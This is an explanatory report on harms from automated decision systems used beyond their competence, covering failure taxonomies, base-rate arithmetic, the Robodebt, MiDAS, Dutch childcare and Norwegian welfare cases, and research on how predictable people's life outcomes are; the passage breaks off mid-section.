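# Harms from automated decision systems used beyond their competence, and how they compare with long-term AI risks

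## What does it mean to use a decision system beyond its competence?

An automated decision system is software whose output wholly or largely determines how an institution treats a person or an application. Welfare agencies use such systems to set benefits, employers to screen applicants, lenders to price loans and hospitals to choose patients for extra care. Judges consult them too. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which over 60% of the US population lived in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools before trial.

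Automated decision systems can use very simple software. *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (Richardson, 2022) proposes a legal definition based on whether a system aids or replaces an official's judgement, regardless of the technique it uses. This definition includes spreadsheets and even paper scoring forms. One of the paper's examples is an Excel formula that the state of Idaho used to cut benefits under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, by 20 or 30% for 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities.

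Automated decision systems are of three main kinds. The simplest is a fixed rule that people write in advance and a computer applies to every case, as when an employer's software rejects all applicants who lack a required qualification. A risk score is a number, computed from past data, that ranks people by how likely some outcome is. A lender's software, for example, scores a loan applicant by how earlier borrowers with similar records repaid. A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text and takes instructions in ordinary language. A benefits office might use one to summarise each applicant's file, and the officer who decides eligibility may then read only the summary.

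When software summarizes a case for an officer, the officer still signs the decision, but the summary may well have settled it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* therefore applies the federal rules to summaries, scores and recommendations that an officer sees while deciding an individual's case. It excludes software that only performs calculations or applies straightforward criteria from the law. This exclusion seems a little too broad, because somebody still has to judge whether the formula matches the law. That judgment was wrong in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated welfare debts by averaging people's income. EPIC's *What's in a Name?*, a survey of definitions from a US privacy group, warns that a less complex system can be just as harmful or inaccurate.

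### Competence, overreach and misuse

The competence of a decision system is the range of tasks and conditions in which someone has shown that it decides well enough for the stakes. The stakes matter because an error rate that is acceptable in a spam filter would be intolerable in software that can stop a disabled person's home care. A system that no one has tested on a task has no established competence at it, even if it might do well.

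Engineers of self-driving cars use a similar idea, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions they designed a vehicle for. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in a storm. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending the concept to AI in general, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She points to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

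Her proposal applies most strongly to language models, which vendors sell for almost any task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that general-purpose systems became more reliable after January 2025 and that companies deployed them far more widely as a result, but that no combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical domains need. A model can therefore be very capable in general even if nobody has established that it can, for example, assess disability claims competently.

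A system that works well at one site can also perform poorly at another. Epic, a large US health software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic claimed a score between 0.76 and 0.83 on a measure of how well the tool ranked patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Hundreds of hospitals deployed the tool before outside researchers measured a score of 0.63 in 2021. Liu and colleagues add that, in that evaluation, the tool missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

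Overreach means using a system outside its competence while mistakenly believing that it works there. Misuse means using it for a purpose that its operator should not pursue, or using it while knowing that it makes errors. Some AI developers define misuse more narrowly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a safety plan for highly capable AI, defines misuse as a user instructing the system to cause harm against its developer's wishes, and classes harm that the system causes without realising it under "mistakes". That scheme fits a lone criminal using a chatbot better than it fits a welfare agency, whose supplier may be content with what the agency does.

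It helps to separate intent from performance, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does. In that paper, a hazard can come from a system succeeding at something people do not want or failing at something they do want. Overreach always involves failure. Misuse can involve either success or failure. A government could track its critics with face recognition that works very well, and an agency could keep cutting benefits with a formula it knows is faulty.

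The same case can involve both overreach and misuse. Indiana signed a $1.4 billion contract with a group of technology companies to automate its welfare system, and denials of applications rose by 54%. The governor persisted with the system. This was overreach if he still believed that the software was sorting applicants correctly, but it had become misuse if he knew that it was turning away eligible people, whatever he had believed when the contract was signed. Different officials in the same agency may also know different things. Outsiders often cannot tell which it was, and *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from the published literature, found that descriptions of risk frequently left intent vague or omitted it. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because evidence of error can correct a mistaken belief, but an operator who already has that evidence needs some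 other reason to stop.

### Four kinds of failure

The Indiana case comes from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, in which Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) catalogued the ways deployed systems fail to work. They started from a database of over 800 incidents and controversies, kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm, and sorted these by cause into four classes.

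Some tasks are impossible because nothing a system could observe would reveal the answer. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to infer "criminality" from a person's appearance. Raji and colleagues see no plausible link between the two, so better code would not help. They also include tasks that are impossible in practice, such as predicting crime from police records, which omit unreported crimes and over-represent the places officers patrol.

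In an engineering failure, the task may be feasible, but developers choose a poor design, build the system badly or leave out a safeguard. After the BBC exposed cheating by international students on English tests in the UK, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. ETS classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to check these results, began cancelling visas. Later estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Raji and colleagues treat this as a design failure because the process put far more effort into finding cheats than into protecting honest test-takers.

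Other systems fail only after deployment, when conditions or users' behavior differ from what the developers planned for. In one year, Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches, which greatly raised the chance of a false match.

The last class is false claims about ability. The American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face recognition product, Rekognition, at its default setting, and the software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, but it had promoted the product with thresholds of 80% or 85%.

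The classes overlap. For example, IBM made inflated claims when it sold its Watson system to hospitals, and the medical records Watson needed were also too fragmented for some of the tasks. The catalogue can't show how often systems fail, because Raji and colleagues selected failures that the press had reported. It can help identify why a system failed, which matters for the remedy. More testing might have rescued a badly built formula, but it could only have confirmed that the Harrisburg project was hopeless. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used the scheme to define "system failures" in its analysis of a much larger set of 9,001 incidents since 2016.

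Raji and colleagues also argued that critics of AI, as much as its promoters, often assume in debates about ethics that the system works. People who write guidelines on trust discuss how to make the public trust AI, but seldom ask whether it has earned that trust. Fairness researchers look for the best tradeoff between fairness and accuracy, as though the accuracy were real. Auditors of hiring software check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether its scores are related to job performance, so a tool that picked candidates at random could pass.

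They allowed for exceptions, among them the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical software, which requires evidence of performance. It is sensible to ask first whether a system works, but a working system can still be wrong to use. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of facial analysis. Reducing its errors on some racial groups does not address the concerns of people who object that governments will use it to oppress them.

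### False positives and base rates

Even saying whether a system works can be misleading. A false positive is a person the system flags who does not have the trait it is meant to detect. The share of flags that are false depends on the system's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of the population that has the trait.

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its system catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

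| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,500 people flagged, 4,900 are honest, so about three in four accusations are false. The share is this high because the 5% error rate applies to honest claimants, who outnumber fraudsters 49 to 1. The chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent is (0.80 × 0.02) ÷ (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98), or about 25%. If 20% of claims were fraudulent, the same error rates would make that chance about 80%.

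The vendor could truthfully advertise this system as 94.7% accurate, since it classifies 94,700 of the claims correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate. The agency would have to cut the error rate on honest claims from 5% to about 1.6% to make even half of the accusations true while catching the same amount of fraud.

*The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) applies the same arithmetic to iBorderCtrl, a proposed system for detecting lies at border crossings. The system catches about 74% of liars and wrongly flags about 24% of truthful travellers. If 5% of travellers lie, fewer than 14% of those flagged are lying. If one traveller in 1,000 lies, the figure falls to 0.3%.

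Developers have even used base rates in their own defence. After researchers trained a neural network to recognise convicted men by their faces, journalists focused on its 89% detection rate. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016), the researchers' reply, objected that with a false positive rate of 7% and a crime rate of 0.36%, a positive result is weak evidence about any individual. On those figures, a person the classifier flags has about a 4% chance of being a criminal. The correction is fair, but it is also a strong reason for police not to use the classifier. The 4% estimate is also generous, because it takes the 89% at face value for a task that Raji and colleagues consider impossible.

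The harm from a false positive depends on what the institution does next. If a clerk rechecks each flagged claim, 4,900 honest claimants may notice only a delay, but if a flag stops payments, they lose their income until they can prove the system wrong.

### What makes social settings hard

The outcomes that institutions most want to predict, such as fraud or violent crime, tend to be rare, and their rates vary from place to place. The Public Safety Assessment, a score that US courts use before trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. The thresholds for detention in these places are far too low, so courts lock up people who pose little danger.

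Software also has no field for some facts about people's lives. In one US state, an assessor filled in a form that determined how much help a person would receive from a carer. The assessor recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee. Anyone who knew the reason would have seen that the answer defeated the purpose of the question. Software can use only the information its designers thought to ask for, and even a language model that reads free text is limited to what somebody wrote down.

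People, unlike the weather, respond to predictions about them and to the decisions that follow. A proposed method for allocating donor kidneys would have ranked patients by how many years of life they stood to gain from a transplant. Wang and colleagues note that this would have weakened patients' incentive to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant. The decision can also alter the predicted outcome. A judge who sets a higher bail because a score predicts reoffending can make reoffending more likely.

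Birhane (2021) concludes in *Automating Ambiguity* that human behaviour is too shifting and ambiguous to predict precisely, even in principle. Rough predictions may still be useful, for example in helping students graduate, a goal they share with their universities. Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which an advising programme guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points.

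Many public services have no such agreement about the goal. Liu and colleagues cite research on how US housing authorities decide who gets a rent voucher, which found that the priority categories loosely combine old ideas about the deserving poor, ties to the local community, and health needs. Officials can work with this mix by settling conflicts case by case. A developer building a score has to choose one outcome to predict, or fix the weights among several, which decides a political question that the housing authority had left open. Testing the score against the chosen outcome cannot show whether that outcome was the right one to choose.

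## How did simple calculation rules harm so many people?

In Australia and Michigan, software that did little more than divide and subtract issued debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people, often when they owed the state nothing. Its fixed rules might have seemed safer than a risk score, because they predicted nothing and anyone could check the arithmetic by hand. Dutch tax officials took back whole years of childcare benefit over small errors, and they used a risk model to help choose which families to check. Norway's welfare agency made a comparable mistake without any such software, so its case helps show how much of the harm came from automation.

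### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight. Recipients report their earnings for each fortnight, and the benefit shrinks as those earnings rise, so someone who loses a job in March gets help in March whatever they earned in January. The tax office's records are less detailed, showing only the total each employer paid a person over a period of up to a full financial year.

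The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared the two sets of records for years, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further. According to the overview by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, asked the employer for details. Occasionally they averaged a person's income over several fortnights, often after the person had agreed that the result matched what they had earned. Averaging was within its competence there, because someone with steady wages earns the average each fortnight.

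Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016, dropped that condition. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the procedure. The software took a person's yearly income from the tax records, divided it evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one. Where the averaged figure was higher, the department asked the person to prove they had not under-reported. If they did not, it demanded that they repay the benefit that the supposed extra income would have cancelled.

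Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then stops work and properly claims benefit for the other 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that benefit falls by 60 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight.

| | Working (13 fortnights) | Studying (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
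| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit claimed | None | Full rate |
| False debt per fortnight | None | A$510 |

In each fortnight of study, the averaged income is A$850 above the threshold, and 60% of A$850 is A$510. Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$6,630, even though every number the student and her employer reported was correct. The department could add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to A$7,293.

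The mistake also tends to disadvantage the recipient. People claim benefit when they earn little and stop claiming when they earn more, so spreading a year's wages evenly shifts income from fortnights without a claim to fortnights with one. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, writes in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed to this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. A student who graduates and starts a full-time job partway through a tax year has earnings much like those in the example, but in reverse order.

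Software could not have corrected this from the tax records, because an annual total doesn't show when someone earned the money. Only payslips, bank statements or the employer could supply that information, and the department left recipients to get it. It asked about work done up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had since closed. The designers left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

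Many people never responded. The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. Others logged in and confirmed a correct figure for their yearly earnings, without being warned that the software would then average it. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to calculate debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them. The notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients who suspected an error had little information they could use to dispute it.

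### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that the law based entitlements on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. A brief to two ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the plan would need new legislation. By March, the version prepared for Cabinet stated that the plan needed none and did not mention averaging. The government expected the package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

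The public found out soon after the department began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. Over that Christmas, newspapers ran many stories about people whose debts were demonstrably wrong, some of whom had first heard about them from debt collectors. There was also a report of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister explaining how averaging produced the errors. Whiteford pointed out the same flaw in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

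The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, opened an investigation. When he asked about the 2014 advice, officials told him that the department had since changed the plan to let recipients correct the tax figures, although the plan had always allowed this. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited his report against their critics from then on.

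Meanwhile, some recipients were winning their appeals. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2021), the judge counted about 29 tribunal decisions up to May 2017 that rejected averaging as the basis for a debt. The department did not appeal. It corrected the winners' debts but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful, but the Department of Social Services did not have the draft finalised. The government backed down in November 2019, after its own Solicitor-General had reached the same conclusion and two recipients had sued.

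Whether this was overreach or misuse depends on what each official knew, and the evidence on that has changed. In 2021 the judge saw little sign that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to assume "a stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands more documents. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people. Some of those who ran the scheme may well have believed in it at first, but it is much harder to believe that they still honestly trusted averaging after the tribunal decisions and public outcry of early 2017.

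The totals vary slightly by source. The Federal Court of Australia found that the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission gave A$746 million for refunds and A$1.751 billion for debts written off. Bill Shorten, the minister who spoke for the government on the report in 2023, used a higher count of 526,000 people and cited the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme, which was designed to save money, had a net cost of A$565 million. None of these figures measures how much people were overcharged. The debts were unlawful because averaging could not prove them, but some recipients had been overpaid. When officials recalculated from payslips, they found that some of these recipients owed at least as much as the government had taken.

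In 2021 the government also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. Documents that the Royal Commission uncovered led to the case being reopened, and in June 2026 a judge approved a second settlement (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). It sets aside up to A$475 million for compensation and up to A$73.5 million more for legal and administrative costs. People from whom the government collected money can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss, or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. The administrators expect to finish the individual payments in July 2028, thirteen years after the first averaged debts.

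The Independent puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion. Nearly three quarters of that is debts that the government had no right to demand and has cancelled or refunded.

### MiDAS

Michigan made much the same arithmetic mistake two years before Australia. In October 2013, its unemployment insurance agency replaced a 30-year-old computer system with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), at a cost of $47 million. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a legal study of software for detecting welfare fraud, reports that the agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of its fraud investigators.

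MiDAS took a claimant's earnings for a quarter and spread them evenly over its weeks. A worker who earned $1,000 a week for six weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of the 13 weeks, including the seven in which she truthfully reported earning nothing. The agency had also transferred data badly from the old system, and MiDAS was missing some of the more recent paper documents, so even the quarterly figures could be wrong.

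People flagged by Robodebt were told they owed money, but people flagged by MiDAS were accused of fraud, which means lying on purpose. Intent is much harder to establish than a debt. Even a perfect record of someone's weekly wages cannot show whether a wrong answer on a form was a lie or a misunderstanding. Better averaging would have reduced the number of false discrepancies but given the agency no evidence of intent, so this part of the system fits well into Raji and colleagues' class of impossible tasks.

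When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Because the software searched back over six years, many of these people had long since returned to work and had no reason to check their accounts. The agency did not email, write or telephone to tell them about the questionnaire. If a claimant did not reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, the software recorded a finding of fraud.

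Benefits stopped at once. The agency then sent a letter, often to the wrong address, demanding up to four times the original benefits plus interest. The letter did not include the facts behind the finding. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but most learned of the finding only after the deadline. The agency left more than 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency accused over 40,000 people in this way. Many faced demands of $10,000 to $50,000, and a few owed more than $187,000. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds. Some people lost their homes, and others struggled to find work because a fraud finding appeared in background checks. The number of bankruptcies is uncertain because Gilman gives two figures, more than 1,000 in one place and over 11,000 in another.

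In 2016 a state review of more than 22,000 of MiDAS's fraud findings concluded that 93% of them involved no fraud. Gilman attributes the review to the agency itself, but a federal appeals court credited it to the state's Auditor General. On the agency's own books, the system would have looked like a success, because suspected fraud rose fivefold within a year and the penalties the state collected rose from $3 million to $69 million a year. The 93% figure covers only the findings reviewed, so it does not measure how many honest claimants MiDAS left alone. Still, an error rate that high gave the agency no basis for presuming guilt, let alone from an unread message.

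Judges who heard appeals had seen the problem much earlier. One wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter." Agency managers responded by complaining about critical judges to a senior official in the hearings system. The automatic findings ended only in 2015, under pressure from the federal government, the press and a lawsuit. In 2017 the legislature required a person to take part in fraud findings. The state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

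For many claimants, the refunds did not cover the damage, and they sued. In the Michigan Supreme Court case *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the claimants argued that the agency had violated their constitutional right to due process, which entitles people to notice and a fair hearing before the state takes their property. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the later settlement paid $20 million to about 3,000 people. That averages somewhat under $7,000 each.

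The class was this small partly because of a deadline. According to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022), the court ruled in 2019 that people could join only if the agency first collected money from them on or after March 9, 2015. MiDAS had been running for 17 months by that date, so anyone who had paid in 2014 was excluded, even if the accusation was false. A separate lawsuit, over money the agency had collected before people's appeals were resolved, later led to a $55 million settlement.

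### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two things went wrong in the Dutch scandal, though accounts often blame an algorithm. A risk model influenced which families the tax authority investigated. A harsh reading of the law then determined what happened to those families, and it would have ruined families no matter how the authority had chosen them.

The Dutch state pays much of the cost of day care, up to 90% for low-income households according to Gilman. Parents received the benefit in advance and had to pay the rest. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority held that they were entitled to no benefit for that year.

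Suppose a year of day care costs €10,000, of which the state pays €8,000 and the parents €2,000, but the parents can show receipts for only €1,800 of their share. Under a proportionate rule, the state would cover 80% of the €9,800 they can account for, which is €7,840, and the parents would repay €160. Under the tax authority's rule, they had to repay the full €8,000, fifty times as much. The highest administrative court accepted this approach for years, until October 2019. Applying the rule required no software, and officials did much of the work themselves.

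The tax authority adopted the risk model in 2013. It scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials checked those with high scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. It also criticised the tax authority for using nationality outside the model, in its searches for organised fraud. Gilman cites an estimate that people of foreign descent were about 3.5 times as likely as others to come under suspicion. Biased software and biased investigators may both have contributed to this disparity, so the estimate does not measure the effect of the model alone.

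The rule caused more of the financial ruin, while the biased model was more responsible for its unequal distribution. If the model had ignored nationality, the investigations would have been spread more fairly, but the families it selected would still have lost everything over a missing receipt. With a proportionate rule, the biased model would still have unjustly subjected foreign families to more checks, but most of those who had made small mistakes would have received small bills.

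As in Australia and Michigan, the accused had to prove their innocence, and the authority would not tell them what was missing from their files. As many as 30,000 parents faced demands, often for thousands of euros that they did not have. Over 1,600 children from affected families went into foster care, though some of them might have been placed there anyway. A parliamentary investigation criticised the mistrust behind the policy, which started from an assumption that 80% of recipients were fraudsters. The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since offered victims €30,000 in compensation, but payment has been slow.

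### What did automation add?

Officials in Norway did serious damage without an algorithm. The welfare agency, NAV, told people on sickness benefit and some related payments that they had to stay in the country to keep their benefits. But European rules that had applied in Norway since 2012 allowed recipients to take these benefits to other countries in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). NAV demanded money back from people who had travelled. Prosecutors charged some of them with fraud, and judges sent some of those charged to prison.

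When the government disclosed the mistake in October 2019, it counted about 2,400 wrongful demands for repayment and at least 48 wrongful convictions, 36 of them with prison sentences. An official inquiry reported the following year that the ministry, prosecutors, defence lawyers and courts had also missed the rule. People handled these cases, including lawyers and judges in the most serious ones, and they repeatedly made the same legal error.

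So severe punishment and lasting mistakes can occur without automation. Automation also does not explain why agencies ignore the people who correct them. Norway's social security tribunal began ruling against NAV in 2017, two years before the government admitted the error, and the Australian tribunal was ruling against averaging in the same period. In both countries, an agency could lose individual cases without having to reconsider the policy behind them.

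Automation made the Australian error far larger. Before Robodebt, the department's staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year. The automated system sent out 20,000 letters a week, roughly fifty times as many. This is a better comparison than the one between 433,000 people in Australia and 2,400 demands in Norway, because the department and the tax records stayed the same. The comparison with Norway would overstate the effect of automation, since Norway has about a fifth of Australia's population and its mistake affected only recipients who went abroad.

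The extra cases were also weaker. Staff had already picked out the files with the clearest signs of overpayment in each year, and the Royal Commission thought these reviews had probably recovered most of the money there was to find. Real debts were rarer among the remaining files, so a larger share of any accusations would have been false even with a sound method of calculation. An agency that pays people to read files has to decide which ones are worth reading, but it loses that reason for restraint once an extra letter costs almost nothing.

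Speed made the errors harder to catch in time. The online system had been fully open for only about four months when the number of people with averaged debts approached 100,000. Appeals take longer than that and settle one person's case at a time. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) contrasts the single administrative decision that switched on Michigan's MiDAS system with the nine years and $20 million settlement it took to undo. Dedyaev argues that such systems drift towards control because agencies can easily count the money they recover, but the hardship they avoid causing never appears in a budget. He also notes that a frontline official can soften a rule for someone in an unusual situation, while a rule written into software stays the same until somebody redesigns it.

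The reversed burden of proof is a less clear case. The Dutch authority imposed it largely through its reading of the law, and a government could impose it with paper forms alone. In Australia and Michigan, though, automation and the reversed burden depended on each other. The software lacked the weekly or fortnightly figures it needed, and getting them from employers would have required the staff whose work it was replacing. Both agencies could automate the decision only by treating the average as true until the accused person disproved it. The projected savings in Australia relied on this, because they were based on most cases involving no work by the department.

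Dedyaev suggests judging welfare software by who bears the loss when it is wrong. He contrasts MiDAS with a Los Angeles County system that identifies people at risk of homelessness so the county can offer them help. If that system picks someone who would have kept their home anyway, the county has wasted some money and the person has lost nothing. The comparison leaves out people the system wrongly misses, who can lose a great deal. It still suggests that Robodebt and MiDAS would have done less harm, even with the faulty averaging, if the agencies had simply collected nothing until they had confirmed the debt with an employer.

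Simple rules are also easy for outsiders to check, but neither agency took advantage of this. Anyone who knew how Robodebt worked could have found the flaw in a few minutes with an example like the student's. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them.

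## How well can a person's future be predicted, by machines or by people?

Robodebt's errors concerned the past, so someone could have checked each debt with an employer. Nobody can check a risk score this way on the day of the decision, because it predicts something that has not happened yet, such as a crime or an eviction. An agency can judge such a score only by how often it turns out right over many people.

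### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test of this sort, a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge. It used data from a long-running study of families who had a child in a large US city around the year 2000. Researchers interviewed the parents when the child was born and again at ages one, three, five and nine. They also visited homes, tested the children's vocabulary and later questioned teachers and the children. Competitors received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

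The researchers had just collected another round of answers, from when the children were 15, that no outsider had seen. The organisers chose six outcomes from it: the child's school grades, the child's "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. Competitors got the answers for half of the families and had to predict the rest. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. Because so many teams worked on the same task, a poor result is hard to blame on one team's choice of method.

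The organisers reported the results as R-squared, which compares a model's errors with those from guessing the average for every family. Each error is the difference between the prediction and the truth. R-squared is 1 minus the sum of the model's squared errors divided by the same sum for the average guess. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. Researchers often describe a score of 0.2 as "explaining 20% of the variation", but at that score the typical error is only about 11% smaller than from guessing the average.

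Salganik and colleagues report that the best entries scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades. For the other four outcomes, the best scores were between 0.03 and 0.06.

For comparison, the organisers built a model with four variables. Three described the mother at the time of the birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The winning entries did only slightly better, and many others did worse. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They tended to be wrong about the same families, those whose children had unusually high or low grades or who had been through an eviction or a layoff.

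A model with a low R-squared can still be useful, especially for predicting rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, which proposes a different measure, points out that 21% of the caregivers in the training data had been laid off but only 6% of the households had been evicted, which makes the R-squared scores for the two outcomes hard to compare. Suppose a model picks out a tenth of all families, 18% of whom will be evicted, while the rate among the rest is 4.7%. Its R-squared is only about 0.03, yet the families it picks are three times as likely as the average family to be evicted. A charity with a small budget for rent support could use the model to decide which families to help, but if a landlord used it to turn families away, 82% of those rejected would not have been evicted.

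### Would more data or newer methods help?

Because the six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 for the same families. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R-squared was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than guessing the average. The selected models' median gain over a model that used a single variable was 0.01.

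Some outcomes were much more predictable, mostly because they change slowly and are easy to forecast from their earlier values with very little machine learning. The model for household income scored 0.53. The model for a teenager's height scored 0.62, and a formula using only the child's sex and height at age nine did about as well.

These results do not transfer directly to a welfare office or a court. Cantrell and colleagues predicted six years ahead, whereas agencies often look only weeks or months ahead, which should be easier. Agencies also tend to have records on far more people, though with less detail about each. But an agency has to apply patterns from past years to new cases, while the researchers trained and tested their models on children of the same age in the same year.

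The Netherlands is a better place to test whether more records would help, because its government keeps linked registers on the whole population. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used registers covering about 6 million people, in many cases going back to 1995. The best model from these teams correctly picked 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked had one.

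Newer methods did not change this. One team adapted a large language model to read each person's records as text, and another used a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Both scored 0.57 on F1, which combines the two percentages above into a score from 0 to 1. The winner, an older method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.59. Adding more people to the data helped little beyond about 100,000.

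A survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people did at least as well as the registers. Its best model scored 0.76, although births were more common in that sample, which inflates the figure. When the organisers tested both models on the same people, the register model still did no better. The survey's main advantage was a question about whether people intended to have a child. A model using only the answers to that question scored 0.64.

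Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the remaining error came from luck. They simulated people whose age, partner and intentions the model knew perfectly, so that only conception, miscarriage and failed contraception were left to chance. The best possible F1 for the survey was then between 0.86 and 0.94. Biological luck therefore explains part of the shortfall, and missing information, imperfect methods and other kinds of luck explain the rest.

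In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) looked for these causes by interviewing 40 families from the Fragile Families study. They deliberately included many children whose grades the best model had predicted badly. One girl's father died after the last interview available to the model. Her mother became depressed, and the previously happy girl began to struggle at school. The model predicted that one boy would average 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he got 1.75 in a term when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games there. His grades recovered after his mother ended this arrangement. Both events happened too late for a survey at age nine to record them.

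Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = spread of outcomes among people with identical records + error in estimating the average for those people

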